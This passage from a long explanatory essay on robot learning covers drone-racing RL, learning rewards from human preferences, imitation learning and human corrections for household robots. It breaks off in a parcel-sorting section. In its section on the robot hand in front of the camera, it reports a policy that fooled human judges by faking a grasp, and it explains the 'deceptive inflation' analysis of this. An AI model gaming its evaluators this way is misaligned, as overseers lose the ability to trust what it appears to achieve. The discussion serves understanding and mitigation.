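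Another team's system, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), used separate planning and control and reached 43.2 kilometres an hour in the main time trial. The teams' vision software also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the advantage of RL. The Delft drone came third in a race between four autonomous drones because it could not detect the others and flew into a slower one. *On Your Own* (2025), a study of drone racing in halls without tracking equipment, lists safe racing between several humans and robots among the unsolved problems.

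### Retraining, and reading the logs after a crash

During the competition, the Delft team trained several policies and named each after its best time in whole seconds. M23 was trained to fly more cautiously than M17. Its training varied most of the drone's physical constants by 50%, rather than 40%, and used a smaller simulated gate so that the policy learned to stay further from the frame. M23 succeeded in 88% of 43 flights, and M17 in five of seven. The team then retrained M17 with twice the weight on keeping the gates in view, which produced the even faster M16.

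Simulation predicted lap times well but not crashes, because it left out most of the vision system's errors. The team therefore had to fly each policy to find out how safe it was. Song and colleagues' policy trained in ten minutes and Swift in 50, but counting successful flights to establish reliability is as slow as counting the factory arm's picks.

Swift's researchers corrected the simulator instead of the reward. They recorded about 50 seconds of real flight and worked out how the drone's motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They then added those differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. A second round changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

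An engineer using Krinner and colleagues' controller could narrow the tunnel if she wanted more distance from the gates. She would know before the flight that the predicted path would stay inside the tunnel, although the real drone might still stray if the model was wrong. With a learned policy, she could shrink the simulated gates or increase a penalty, but she would then have to retrain and test the policy, as with the docking robot.

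Engineers can't trace a crash to a faulty line in a network's weights, so they reconstruct the flight from the logs. Both of M17's crashes happened because hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its 16 g limit, which made its readings wrong, and the software lost track of where the drone was. Bahnam and colleagues found this by comparing the measured acceleration with the acceleration expected from the physics of the motors' thrust. They also used each position estimate to project the gates onto the camera images, and only the projection from the physics-based estimate lined up with the real gates.

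The team fixed the problem with a hand-written rule. When the accelerometer reading differs too much from the physical model's value, the software uses the model's value and relies more on the camera. M17 then completed its three remaining flights. This is weak evidence, because a drone that crashes half the time would complete three flights in a row one time in eight, but the corrected software also accurately reproduced the earlier crashes from their logs. The policy receives a position estimate from separate software, so the team did not have to retrain it. Guido de Croon, one of the Delft researchers, explained in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the network had trained in a bare physics simulator without images.

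## The simulated backflip: a behaviour easier to judge than to write down

A stopwatch can show which flight in a drone race was better, but no instrument measures how good a backflip is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained the hopper, a simulated robot with a single jointed leg, to do a backflip without programming the motion or writing a reward for it. A person looked at pairs of short clips and picked the better one, about 900 times in less than an hour. The hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and do it again.

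Earlier researchers had trained robots from human rankings, but on much simpler tasks. The 2017 version made the method practical for large neural networks. People now call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies also use it to train chatbots.

### From 900 choices to a backflip

The method uses two neural networks. One is the policy, which sets the torques of the hopper's motors. The other is a *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would like what the hopper is doing at each instant. Training repeats these steps:

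1. The hopper moves under its current policy, which is random at first.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the recording, each 1.5 seconds long, and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the software discards the pair.
4. An algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
5. TRPO, one of the algorithms in the Kindred study, adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward.

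To fit the reward model, the algorithm needs a link between rewards and choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the predicted rewards of the two clips, each summed over the whole clip. Then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The algorithm penalises the model by −ln of the probability it gave to the person's choice, which is 0.31 for clip 1 and 1.31 for clip 2, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

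People sometimes press the wrong key. If the model rates clip 1 ten points higher and the person picks clip 2 by mistake, the penalty is 10, which could distort the model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits the penalty for any single choice to about 3.

The person has to watch only a small part of the robot's practice. The hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work. The 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of video, about 1% of the practice time, and the reward model scored the rest.

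The person has to keep answering while the policy improves. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, training sometimes went wrong. In Pong, for instance, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it hit the ball back and forth endlessly. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that a changing policy reaches situations nobody has judged, where the reward model may greatly overestimate the reward.

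Since nobody can measure the quality of a backflip, the best evidence for the method comes from eight simulated robot tasks with a known score. Policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task, without access to that score, came close to policies that RL had trained on the score itself. However, the researchers ran each task only once with human judges, and on two tasks the judge was one of the researchers.

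### Motion, score or judgement

A person who wants a backflip could write down the motion, write a score for the motion, or only judge the result.

The factory arm's program is a written motion. Writing a one-second flip the same way would take 30 to 120 torques, because the simulated robots in this study made between 10 and 40 decisions a second and the hopper has three motors. An error in an early torque would change the effect of all the later ones. A person can't demonstrate the flip, because nobody has a body like the hopper's. A computer could search for the torques, since the simulator's equations describe the physics exactly, but it would need a way to score each attempt.

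Christiano and colleagues thought it "unclear how to hand-engineer a reward function" for the backflip. OpenAI's post qualifies this, because its authors spent two hours writing one, and it worked:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Because the formula multiplies spin by height, the hopper earns more for spinning high in the air. With the last two terms at zero, a spin of 5 radians a second earns 6.5 at a height of 1 and 8 at a height of 2. But the formula has no term for landing upright or for anything else that makes a flip look good. OpenAI found the resulting backflip much less elegant than the one trained from human choices.

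Writing a score partly worked, but the score left out qualities that its authors could recognise at a glance. This is a single comparison, and the people who judged elegance had also developed the method. They might have written a better score with another two hours.

A later experiment on a real robot shows more precisely why such a score is hard to write. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, wanted a one-legged robot weighing 12 kilograms to do a front flip. They compared three rewards in simulation:

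| Reward during the flight phase | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Rotation speed of the thigh | It flapped its knee at up to 8.7 radians a second and never left the ground |
| Angular momentum of the whole robot | It jumped with its leg extended, reached 4.8 radians a second and did not complete the flip |
| Rotation speed of the whole robot | It jumped, folded its leg, sped up from 7.4 to 10.6 radians a second and completed the flip |

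The first two rewards fail, though all three sound like reasonable descriptions of a flip. The first fails because the thigh and the calf can swing in opposite directions without turning the robot over. The second measures rotation speed multiplied by inertia (how strongly the robot resists being turned), so the robot earns no extra reward for folding its leg to spin faster, as a figure skater pulls in their arms. At 4.8 radians a second, a full turn takes 1.3 seconds, but the reward allowed only 0.55 seconds for the flight. With the third reward and some protection for the hardware, the real robot completed the flip, which Kang and colleagues believe was a first for a robot of this kind.

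Engineers can write a score for a flip if they know enough mechanics and try several versions. *Learning Motion Skills with Adaptive Assistive Curriculum Force in Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes how researchers split a humanoid's backflip into five phases and changed the reward from phase to phase. But someone who watched two seconds of a robot flapping its knees would know that it wasn't doing a flip, even without knowing what angular momentum is.

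The simulated hopper meets the usual conditions for hard-coding. Its physics is known exactly, it has three motors, and it has one behaviour to perform. Yet people found it hard to state what they wanted in terms a computer could measure. The usual conditions should therefore include another, that someone can specify good behaviour. This condition is easy to overlook with the factory arm and the line follower, since a taught position or a light reading of 50 is already a full specification.

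Judges also need to be told what to look for. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid judges written instructions for the tasks with known scores. For the hopper's ordinary task of moving forward, they had to look first at how far its centre moved to the right, then at how high it was. For a four-legged robot, the instructions put standing upright first, and the robot learned better from these judges than from a simulated judge that compared the true scores. Such instructions are much easier to write than a formula, but their wording still affects what the robot learns.

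Suppose the hopper lands too hard. An engineer with a written reward can add a penalty for impact and retrain the policy. With the reward model, she can choose clips with soft landings without knowing how to measure softness, but she can't set how much softness should count. She also can't tell from the model's 4,000-plus parameters whether it now rewards soft landings or just lower jumps, so she has to watch more clips.

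### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post describes a failure of the same method. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the judges approved.

This can happen without any intention to deceive. The judges chose by what they saw on the screen, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. A hand that blocked the view therefore earned about as much reward as a real grasp, and blocking the view was easier to learn.

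*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens when a judge sees only part of the situation and the software ignores this. Training then maximises the value the judge would expect from the part they can see, rather than the true value of what the robot does.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. From the camera's angle, a hand parked in front of the object looks the same as a real grasp. The judge believes that 80% of such pictures show a real grasp, so they value each one at 8. One policy tries to grasp the object and succeeds half the time, and the judge can see when it misses. Another policy always parks the hand in front of the object.

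| Policy | Average value to the judge | True average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 4 | 5 |
| Parks the hand | 8 | 0 |

Training would favour the policy that never grasps anything. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the policy leads the judge to overestimate its results. They also define *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up some real value to make a good impression. For example, a robot might hold every object up to the camera and so pack fewer boxes. They prove that if the same situation always produces the same picture, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't must show at least one of these faults.

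OpenAI dealt with the fake grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. A second camera or a pressure sensor in the fingers could also expose the fake grasp. Such additions prevent a trick that somebody has noticed, but they may not prevent others.

The software could also take into account what the judge can't see. Lang and colleagues found that this sometimes recovers the true values, but in other cases several sets of values fit the choices equally well. In the example, the software can learn from the choices only that the picture is worth 8 on average. A grasp could be worth 10 and a parked hand 0, or both could be worth 8, and more comparisons from the same camera would not show which is right. The method also requires a correct model of the judge's beliefs, which is hard to obtain.

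Judges who know what the policy tends to do are harder to fool. The gap between appearance and reality would disappear if a judge knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. It is more practical to show judges some uncut runs from several angles. Once they have seen the parked hand from the side, they will no longer believe that 80% of the pictures show a grasp.

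Some properties never appear on video. The standard rewards for the simulated robots penalised large torques, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because a viewer can't see torque. Removing it did no damage in a simulator. But Kang and colleagues' real robot broke a gear in early tests, so they had to add a penalty for the load on the transmission. If people trained a real robot only by comparing clips, they might well choose a flip that breaks a gear.

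### Language models that write the reward

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of RL researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not as good as they could be. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) adds that papers on legged robots often leave out how much reward tuning their results required.

Eureka uses a language model for the trial and error. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 reward functions in code. The software trained a policy on each and measured how well it did. It then gave GPT-4 the best reward, with a record of how each of the reward's terms had changed during training, and asked for 16 improved versions. After five rounds it had tried 80 rewards. Without the record of the terms, scores on one group of tasks fell by 29% on average.

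Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, and report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of them. That figure, 24 of the 29 tasks, includes ties, according to their detailed results. The average improvement was 52%. Eureka also did better when it started from a human reward than from nothing, even if the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

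However, Eureka needs a measure of success to choose between its rewards, and the backflip has no such measure. Ma and colleagues replaced the measure with a person's written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to the original Eureka gait, although it was slightly slower.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combines reward code with human judgements like those used in 2017. A language model writes six reward functions, the software trains a policy on each, and a person watches a video of each policy and picks the best and the worst. The model then uses these choices to write six more reward functions. Yu and colleagues count five rounds as 49 comparisons. On the harder tasks, earlier preference methods mostly failed with 49 comparisons, and even with 15,000 they usually did worse than ICPL. At four seconds each,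 15,000 comparisons would take a person nearly 17 hours.

These figures come from a simulated judge that always picked the policy with the better true score. Yu and colleagues also ran trials with people, who chose less consistently, and found that the method still worked. In one trial, the researchers wanted a humanoid to jump like a real human but had no measure of success. The humanoid learned to bend both legs and jump stably. As with the backflip, people only judged the results, but this time the method produced a reward that an engineer can read and edit.

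A language model's first attempt at a reward can be hardly better than chance. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a test that used pairs of recordings of a real robot steered by a person by remote control. Each pair contained a success and a failure, and a good reward should score the success higher. Rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt did so 53.9% of the time on average over three tasks. When a causal model of the task guided the language model, the figure rose to 96.5%. The researchers didn't train a policy on these rewards, and a reward that ranks such recordings correctly may still have loopholes that a learning algorithm would find.

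### Language models as judges, and the shortage of real ones

A language model can also do the judging. In Jian, Wei and colleagues' *LAPP* (2025), GPT-4o compares pairs of movements and a reward model learns from its choices. *LAPP* uses the 2017 formula but assumes an error rate of 15% instead of 10%. The language model receives tables of speeds, heights and foot contacts, because Jian and colleagues thought the models of the time were too weak at following fine movements on video. A hand blocking a camera therefore can't mislead the language model, but the model has no information about anything missing from the tables.

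With this method, a simulated four-legged robot learned a backflip, which Jian and colleagues say it could not learn from rewards written by people or by language models. This is too strong as a general claim about flips, since the one-legged robot and the humanoid both learned theirs from hand-written rewards. LAPP also keeps a hand-written reward and adds the learned one to it. Models that do judge from images have another weakness. They can give the same movement contradictory scores when someone rewords the instruction, as the title of *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) indicates.

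*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most studies of preference learning in robotics replace human judges with a formula to save money. This is a serious gap because people make mistakes that a formula can't, such as mistaking a parked hand for a grasp. *PAWS* (2026) warns that its newer method, tested only in simulation, can pick up the biases of the people who judge.

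*OHP-RL* (2026) reports three tasks on a real Franka robot arm, including one in which it had to press a bell safely from above. When a person stepped in to correct the arm, the researchers treated that as a sign of what the person preferred.

Real robots make every question to a person expensive, because the robot may have to wait for the answer. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) proposes starting with a rough hand-written reward and using people's choices only to learn what it gets wrong:

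total reward = hand-written reward + learned correction

For the hopper, the first term could be the formula that OpenAI wrote in two hours. The judges would then not have to teach the robot that a backflip involves spinning backwards, and could use their choices to teach it how to land.

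## Household manipulation: robots taught by demonstration and correction

The hopper had three motors, a simulator with exact physics and one task to learn. A robot that folds laundry or makes coffee in people's homes has none of these advantages. Its two arms have a dozen joints, nobody has simple equations for how a crumpled shirt slides through a gripper, and households want it to fold towels as well as shirts. Developers have therefore turned to policies that learn from people, who first demonstrate a task and later correct the robot while it works.

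### What a script would have to list

On paper, a script for folding a T-shirt is short:

```
lift(highest_point)
left = find(shoulder_seam)          # often hidden inside the heap
grip(left_hand, left)
right = find(other_shoulder_seam)   # may hang behind the shirt
grip(right_hand, right)
lay_flat()
fold(sleeves)
fold(hem_to_collar)
```

Any of these lines can fail. The seam may be out of sight, the fingers may catch two layers of cloth, or the shirt may be inside out, and the engineer has to write a repair for each case. If each of the eight lines can go wrong in five ways, one kind of garment needs 40 repairs. She also cannot list every state the shirt could be in. Even a rough description of a crumpled shirt takes perhaps 100 points with three coordinates each. At ten levels per coordinate, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible situations, compared with 10²⁰ for the arm that bounced a ball on a racket.

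*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a two-armed robot on tasks like these. The robot handled 11 types of laundry, from jeans and towels to button-up shirts and underwear. To make a double espresso, it had to pick up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee), place it on the grinder, grind the beans, press the grounds flat, lock the portafilter into the machine, bring a cup, run the shot and serve it. The espresso would be easier to script than the laundry because the machine is rigid and stays in place. But a script's positions would fit only one machine on one counter, and other kitchens are set up differently.

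### Why small mistakes grow

The simplest alternative to a script is imitation learning. Here, the robot learns from a few dozen folds that a person performs by remote control. As with the line follower, small mistakes compound. Suppose the left hand closes a centimetre too far in and grips two layers of cloth. The demonstrator never did that, so no recording shows how to let go and try again. The policy's next command is little better than a guess and may crumple the shirt further.

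Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. Let e be the probability that the policy makes a mistake, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 200, the policy errs only once in 1,000 decisions in familiar states. Even so, the extra cost can reach 0.001 × 200² = 40, equivalent to failing a fifth of the task's 200 steps.

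The worst case is when all the mistakes come at the start. An average rate of 0.001 over 200 steps allows a 20% chance of a mistake in the first step, for example in choosing where to grip. If that mistake spoils all 200 steps, the average loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40. If a mistake is equally likely at every step, the average loss is about 19, because a mistake halfway through spoils only the second half. In both cases the loss grows faster than the length of the task, and doubling T to 400 raises the bound to 160.

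The bound is pessimistic for tasks in which the robot drifts back on course by itself. It also becomes useless for long tasks. Physical Intelligence's arms receive 50 commands a second, so 200 steps last four seconds. Making an espresso in 200 seconds takes 10,000 steps, which makes eT² 100,000, ten times the maximum possible loss.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

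1. An expert demonstrates the task, and an algorithm fits a policy to the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included.
3. The expert gives the right action for each state that the robot reached.
4. The software adds these answers to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to everything. Then the robot runs the new policy, and so on.

The data now include the shirt gripped by two layers and the right response to it. Up to constants, the extra loss falls to ueT, where u is the most a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If each mistake adds one step, the 200-step task loses 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 steps instead of 40.

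The lower figure depends on two conditions. First, the error rate e, now measured over the states the robot reaches, must stay at 0.001, which is harder because those states are messier than the expert's. Second, the expert must be able to recover from the robot's mistakes. If the robot drops a cup and breaks it, no expert can repair the damage, so u may be as large as T and the bound returns to 40. The method also needs many rounds, roughly in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues tested it on two video games and on handwriting recognition, where mistakes cause no physical damage.

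### Taking over the controls

DAgger's third step is awkward for people because it's hard to say what a dozen joints should have done at each instant, 50 times a second. In a variant called HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes the controls when it does badly. The software records the person's actions, and the algorithm learns to copy them.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses takeovers, but its system, HIL-SERL, learns from them by RL. A person first steers the arm for around five minutes to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network trained to tell them apart supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero before that. The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising.

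During practice, the person can override the policy with a SpaceMouse, a knob that they push or twist in the direction the robot's hand should move. The software keeps one store of data for demonstrations and another for practice. It saves the person's actions in both stores but the robot's only in the practice store, and draws each training batch equally from the two. A few seconds of human steering therefore affect training much more than a few seconds of the robot's practice.

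If a person repeatedly steers the robot all the way to success, the algorithm overestimates how promising the earlier states were, and training may become unstable. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when people made specific corrections and otherwise left the robot to explore.

They trained 12 skills this way and compared most of them with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. Here are five of them:

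| Skill | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a cable into a clip | 1¼ hours | 95% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1½ hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2½ hours | 26% | 100% |
| Stretch a belt over two pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Across the 12 skills, imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and HIL-SERL 100%. HIL-SERL also took 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for imitation. It can become faster than its human teachers because rewards count for less the later they come, whereas a policy trained to copy people also picks up their hesitations. The researchers ran these tests themselves, with 100 attempts per skill. A hundred successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the robot fails less than about 3% of the time.

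HIL-SERL needed takeovers to learn the difficult skills reliably. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, it inserted the memory card in 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard panel. It learned to flip an object in a pan without takeovers, succeeding in every attempt after demonstrations and practice.

The robot also assembled an IKEA shelf by running three learned skills in sequence, with scripted motions in between. HIL-SERL completed the shelf in ten out of ten trials and HG-DAgger in one. Tested separately, HG-DAgger's three skills succeeded in 77%, 79% and 35% of attempts. Each skill could have two tries, so HG-DAgger should have completed about half of the shelves if the tries were independent. Its one success in ten suggests they were not. A panel left slightly crooked by one skill may put the next policy in a state that its data hardly covered, which is the problem Ross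 and Bagnell described, on the scale of whole skills.

Luo and colleagues say that their policies also greatly outperform hand-designed controllers, but the baselines in their main results are all learned, so those results don't support that claim. Most of the skills were assembly jobs on a prepared bench, often with the part already in the gripper, and a factory engineer might script some of them well. The training times add up to nearly 24 hours for 12 skills, and a person had to supervise most of that time. At two hours each, a hundred household skills would take 200 hours to train.

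### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Physical Intelligence starts each skill from a vision-language-action model (VLA) that it has already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks. Robot data on this scale is scarce. For a new task, the company adds demonstrations, and then the robot practises in rounds. It attempts the task hundreds of times, people label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct a mistake.

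A second network, the *value function*, learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 3,000 steps at one moment and 2,900 a second later, the robot has used 50 steps to make 100 steps of progress, so its actions were 50 steps better than expected. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 3,100 instead, the actions were 150 steps worse than expected. This difference is called the *advantage*.

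The software then labels every recorded action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". In most tasks, about the best 40% of the robot's own actions get the positive label. Human corrections always get it, on the assumption that experts correct well. The policy trains on all the recordings, including the bad ones, and learns to associate each label with the matching behaviour. When the robot works, the policy always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of behaviour it learned from the positively labelled actions.

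| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with takeovers | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none | over 90% |
| 11 types of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 | 287 | under 90% |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | over 90% |
| Folding, labelling and stacking boxes | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round | about 90% |

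The main baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of the task, before any practice. On the varied laundry and espresso tasks, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved failures. In box assembly, though, successes per hour fell after the first round of practice and doubled only after the second.

These are all the company's own figures. Amin and colleagues report human effort in attempts rather than hours, but if each attempt used its full time limit, the 429 corrected espresso attempts would have taken about 24 hours and the 287 corrected garment attempts about 40. People also had to label the other attempts and reset the scene after each one. Making an espresso takes much longer than inserting a memory card, so these totals don't show that the method is less efficient than HIL-SERL.

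There is less evidence on how the robot performs in unfamiliar homes. It made espresso for 13 hours straight, and in a new home it folded laundry it had never handled before for over two hours without interruption. But the success rates come from test set-ups the company chose, with the arms on a fixed mount, and results from one home are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in another.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) studies takeovers with a UR5e arm on five tasks, including precise assembly and long jobs with deformable objects, and starts each task with 20 demonstrations. It compares its method with public versions of HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger, adapted to its robot. The researchers also tested some final policies separately without anyone intervening, a useful precaution because a person's interventions may account for success during training. Luo and colleagues suspected that their training curves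 overstated HG-DAgger's performance for this reason.

### Removing one fault

Suppose a household notices that its robot leaves T-shirts with the collar facing down. In the factory cell, an engineer corrected a bad grip by lowering one taught position by 1.5 millimetres. A VLA has no such number to adjust, so people have to change what the policy learns from.

Amin and colleagues tried this with an orange T-shirt, laid flat in a position from which the policy often folded it wrongly. They counted an attempt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. They describe this as relatively little data, which is true compared with the original training. But at the limit of 200 seconds per attempt, collecting the data for one shirt in one starting position could take up to 67 hours of robot time.

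It is unclear how much of this improvement came from people. The main text attributes it entirely to RL without takeovers, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment. The difference matters because a household could more easily leave a robot to practise overnight than stand beside it for hundreds of corrections. Even without takeovers, someone or something has to judge each fold and lay the shirt out again.

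Takeovers also become less useful as the robot improves. They disrupt its work, and even experts correct it inconsistently. An expert can stop the robot from dropping a cup, but can hardly show it how to move slightly faster throughout a fold. The company collected no corrections for T-shirts and shorts because the robot was already working at nearly the expert's speed.

### Who can teach, and what they mean by "good"

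People can teach a robot without programming it, but steering two arms through a fold takes practice, and Physical Intelligence used expert operators for its corrections. People can give simpler feedback by choosing between clips, as the judges did for the backflip, or by praising and scolding the robot while it acts. Praise is easy to give but harder for an algorithm to use, because whether people praise an action depends on what the robot normally does.

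MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed this with a virtual dog. Online workers had to train it to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between punishment and reward, which the researchers scored from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, some dogs walked straight across the green squares, some took a needless detour around them, and some took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. This is how the workers scored its first step:

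| The dog's earlier behaviour | Average score for the detour |
|---|---|
| Crossed the green squares | +9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

So the same action earned praise from people who saw it as an improvement and punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback resembles the advantage, the quantity that Physical Intelligence computes with a value function:

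advantage = value of this action − average value of what the policy would do

Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that normally crosses the green squares, but 6 − 10 = −4 for one that normally takes the best route. The best route has an advantage of 10 − 10 = 0 for a dog that always takes it, which would explain why people stop praising a robot that has learned its task.

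An algorithm that treats praise as a fixed rating of the action can learn the wrong behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, using TAMER, an older method. They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a pink ball, then taught it to drive forward when only a cylinder was present. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. When they rewarded it once for this, it drove off. The single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, so it lowered the robot's rating for staying still.

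Their own algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly:

change in parameters = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the recent action more likely

With this rule, even faint praise strengthens an action. The software also credits feedback to what the robot did 0.2 seconds earlier, because people take time to react. The TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following the ball or backing away from it, in under two minutes each. For one of them, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

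However, the trainer was one of the researchers, and the researchers had built the image processing by hand around the colours of the two objects. Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, cite a study in which experts taught a robot a task in the time allowed but inexperienced users did not. Their survey also reports that teachers tend to give more praise than punishment, and to give less feedback overall as training goes on. An algorithm has to allow for both habits, or it may treat a tired teacher's silence as disapproval.

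### What else a correction changes

A policy that performs many tasks with one set of parameters may change in unintended ways. Sheidlower, Aronson and Short (2024) argue in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior* that feedback on one task could alter the robot's behaviour in an unrelated one, and that an update from the manufacturer could do the same. They did not measure how often this happens. Such side effects are plausible, since training the line follower to turn more gently could also change any of its 17 numbers, but a small correction to a large model might have hardly any. Testing a household robot on its other tasks before and after a correction would help show whether they occur.

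Such tests take much longer than reading a script, which was all the factory engineer had to do. Checking all 11 types of laundry after a correction, with 30 attempts each and up to 500 seconds per attempt, can take 46 hours. Thirty successes in a row would still be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

To limit the problem, Physical Intelligence trains a separate specialist policy for each task. Correcting the espresso policy therefore cannot affect the one that folds laundry, although a correction for shirts may still affect how the robot folds towels. The company also starts each round of training from the original pre-trained model, using all the data collected so far, because continuing from the latest version risked gradual drift. Earlier corrections stay in the training data, but the new policy may not follow them.

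Sheidlower and colleagues propose a more radical separation, in which a large model generates a small, independent policy for each task. They trained 74,000 small networks on 64 tasks in a simulated grid world, such as going to a blue box, and then trained a model to produce a network's parameters from a task description. A single generated policy scored 0.77 on average, where a perfect policy would score close to 1 and random actions scored 0.20. When 16 generated policies voted on each action, the score rose to 0.89. The five-by-five grid is much simpler than a kitchen, and the generated policies are neural networks that nobody can read. However, they stay the same until the user asks for a change, so the user can learn how they behave.

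### What people believe about a robot that learns

Users have to judge what a learning robot has learned by watching it, and they often get it wrong. In three experiments for *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent*, Walker (2025) showed people videos of a robot gathering information for its own learning and asked how competent and curious it seemed. The experiments found gaps between what the robot was doing and what people believed about it. Someone correcting a robot may take over just as it is about to learn something if they mistake its exploration for incompetence, or stop correcting it too early if they think it has already learned.

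Showing users the policy itself may not help. Akalin and Loutfi warn that displaying the robot's internal model can confuse non-specialists, and they prefer simpler signals. In one study they describe, trainers waited for a robot called Leonardo to make eye contact before continuing, because they took this as a sign that it was ready.

Walker developed software for people who review robot failures. It condenses long recordings from cameras and other sensors into short summaries, and user studies gave evidence that the summaries help people find and diagnose problems. But both robots in those studies, a mobile robot with an arm and an industrial picking cell, were programmed as finite state machines, in which an engineer defines each stage and the conditions for moving to the next. A summary can therefore refer to the stage in which the robot failed. A policy that maps images directly to motions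 has no such stages unless its developers add them.

Physical Intelligence's model has something similar. It predicts the next part of the task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then produces motions that depend on that prediction. The value function can also help a reviewer, because its estimate drops when the robot makes a mistake. In Amin and colleagues' examples, the drops match the moments when something visibly went wrong. A user who sees these words and the drop can tell that the robot failed while picking up the cup, but not why it gripped the cup by the rim or whether yesterday's correction changed its grip.

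## Parcel sorting: hand-built and learned parts in one system

A robot in a parcel sorting centre picks up boxes, padded envelopes and plastic bags it has never handled before, but almost everything else stays the same, including its task and the positions of the bin, conveyor and lamps. Engineers can therefore decide separately for each part of the system whether to write it by hand or have an algorithm learn it.

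Ambi Robotics, of Berkeley, California, builds such robots. The shipping company Pitney Bowes began testing them at the end of 2020. According to Automated Warehouse's *Pitney Bowes amps up e-commerce operations with Ambi Robotics*, a Pitney Bowes vice president said they sorted 325 parcels an hour, about double what a person could do. Ambi has since claimed a rate of over 500 parcels an hour.

### One pick, part by part

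Two cameras photograph the bin from slightly different positions. A point on a parcel appears further to one side in one picture than in the other, and the size of this shift gives its distance:

Z = fB / d

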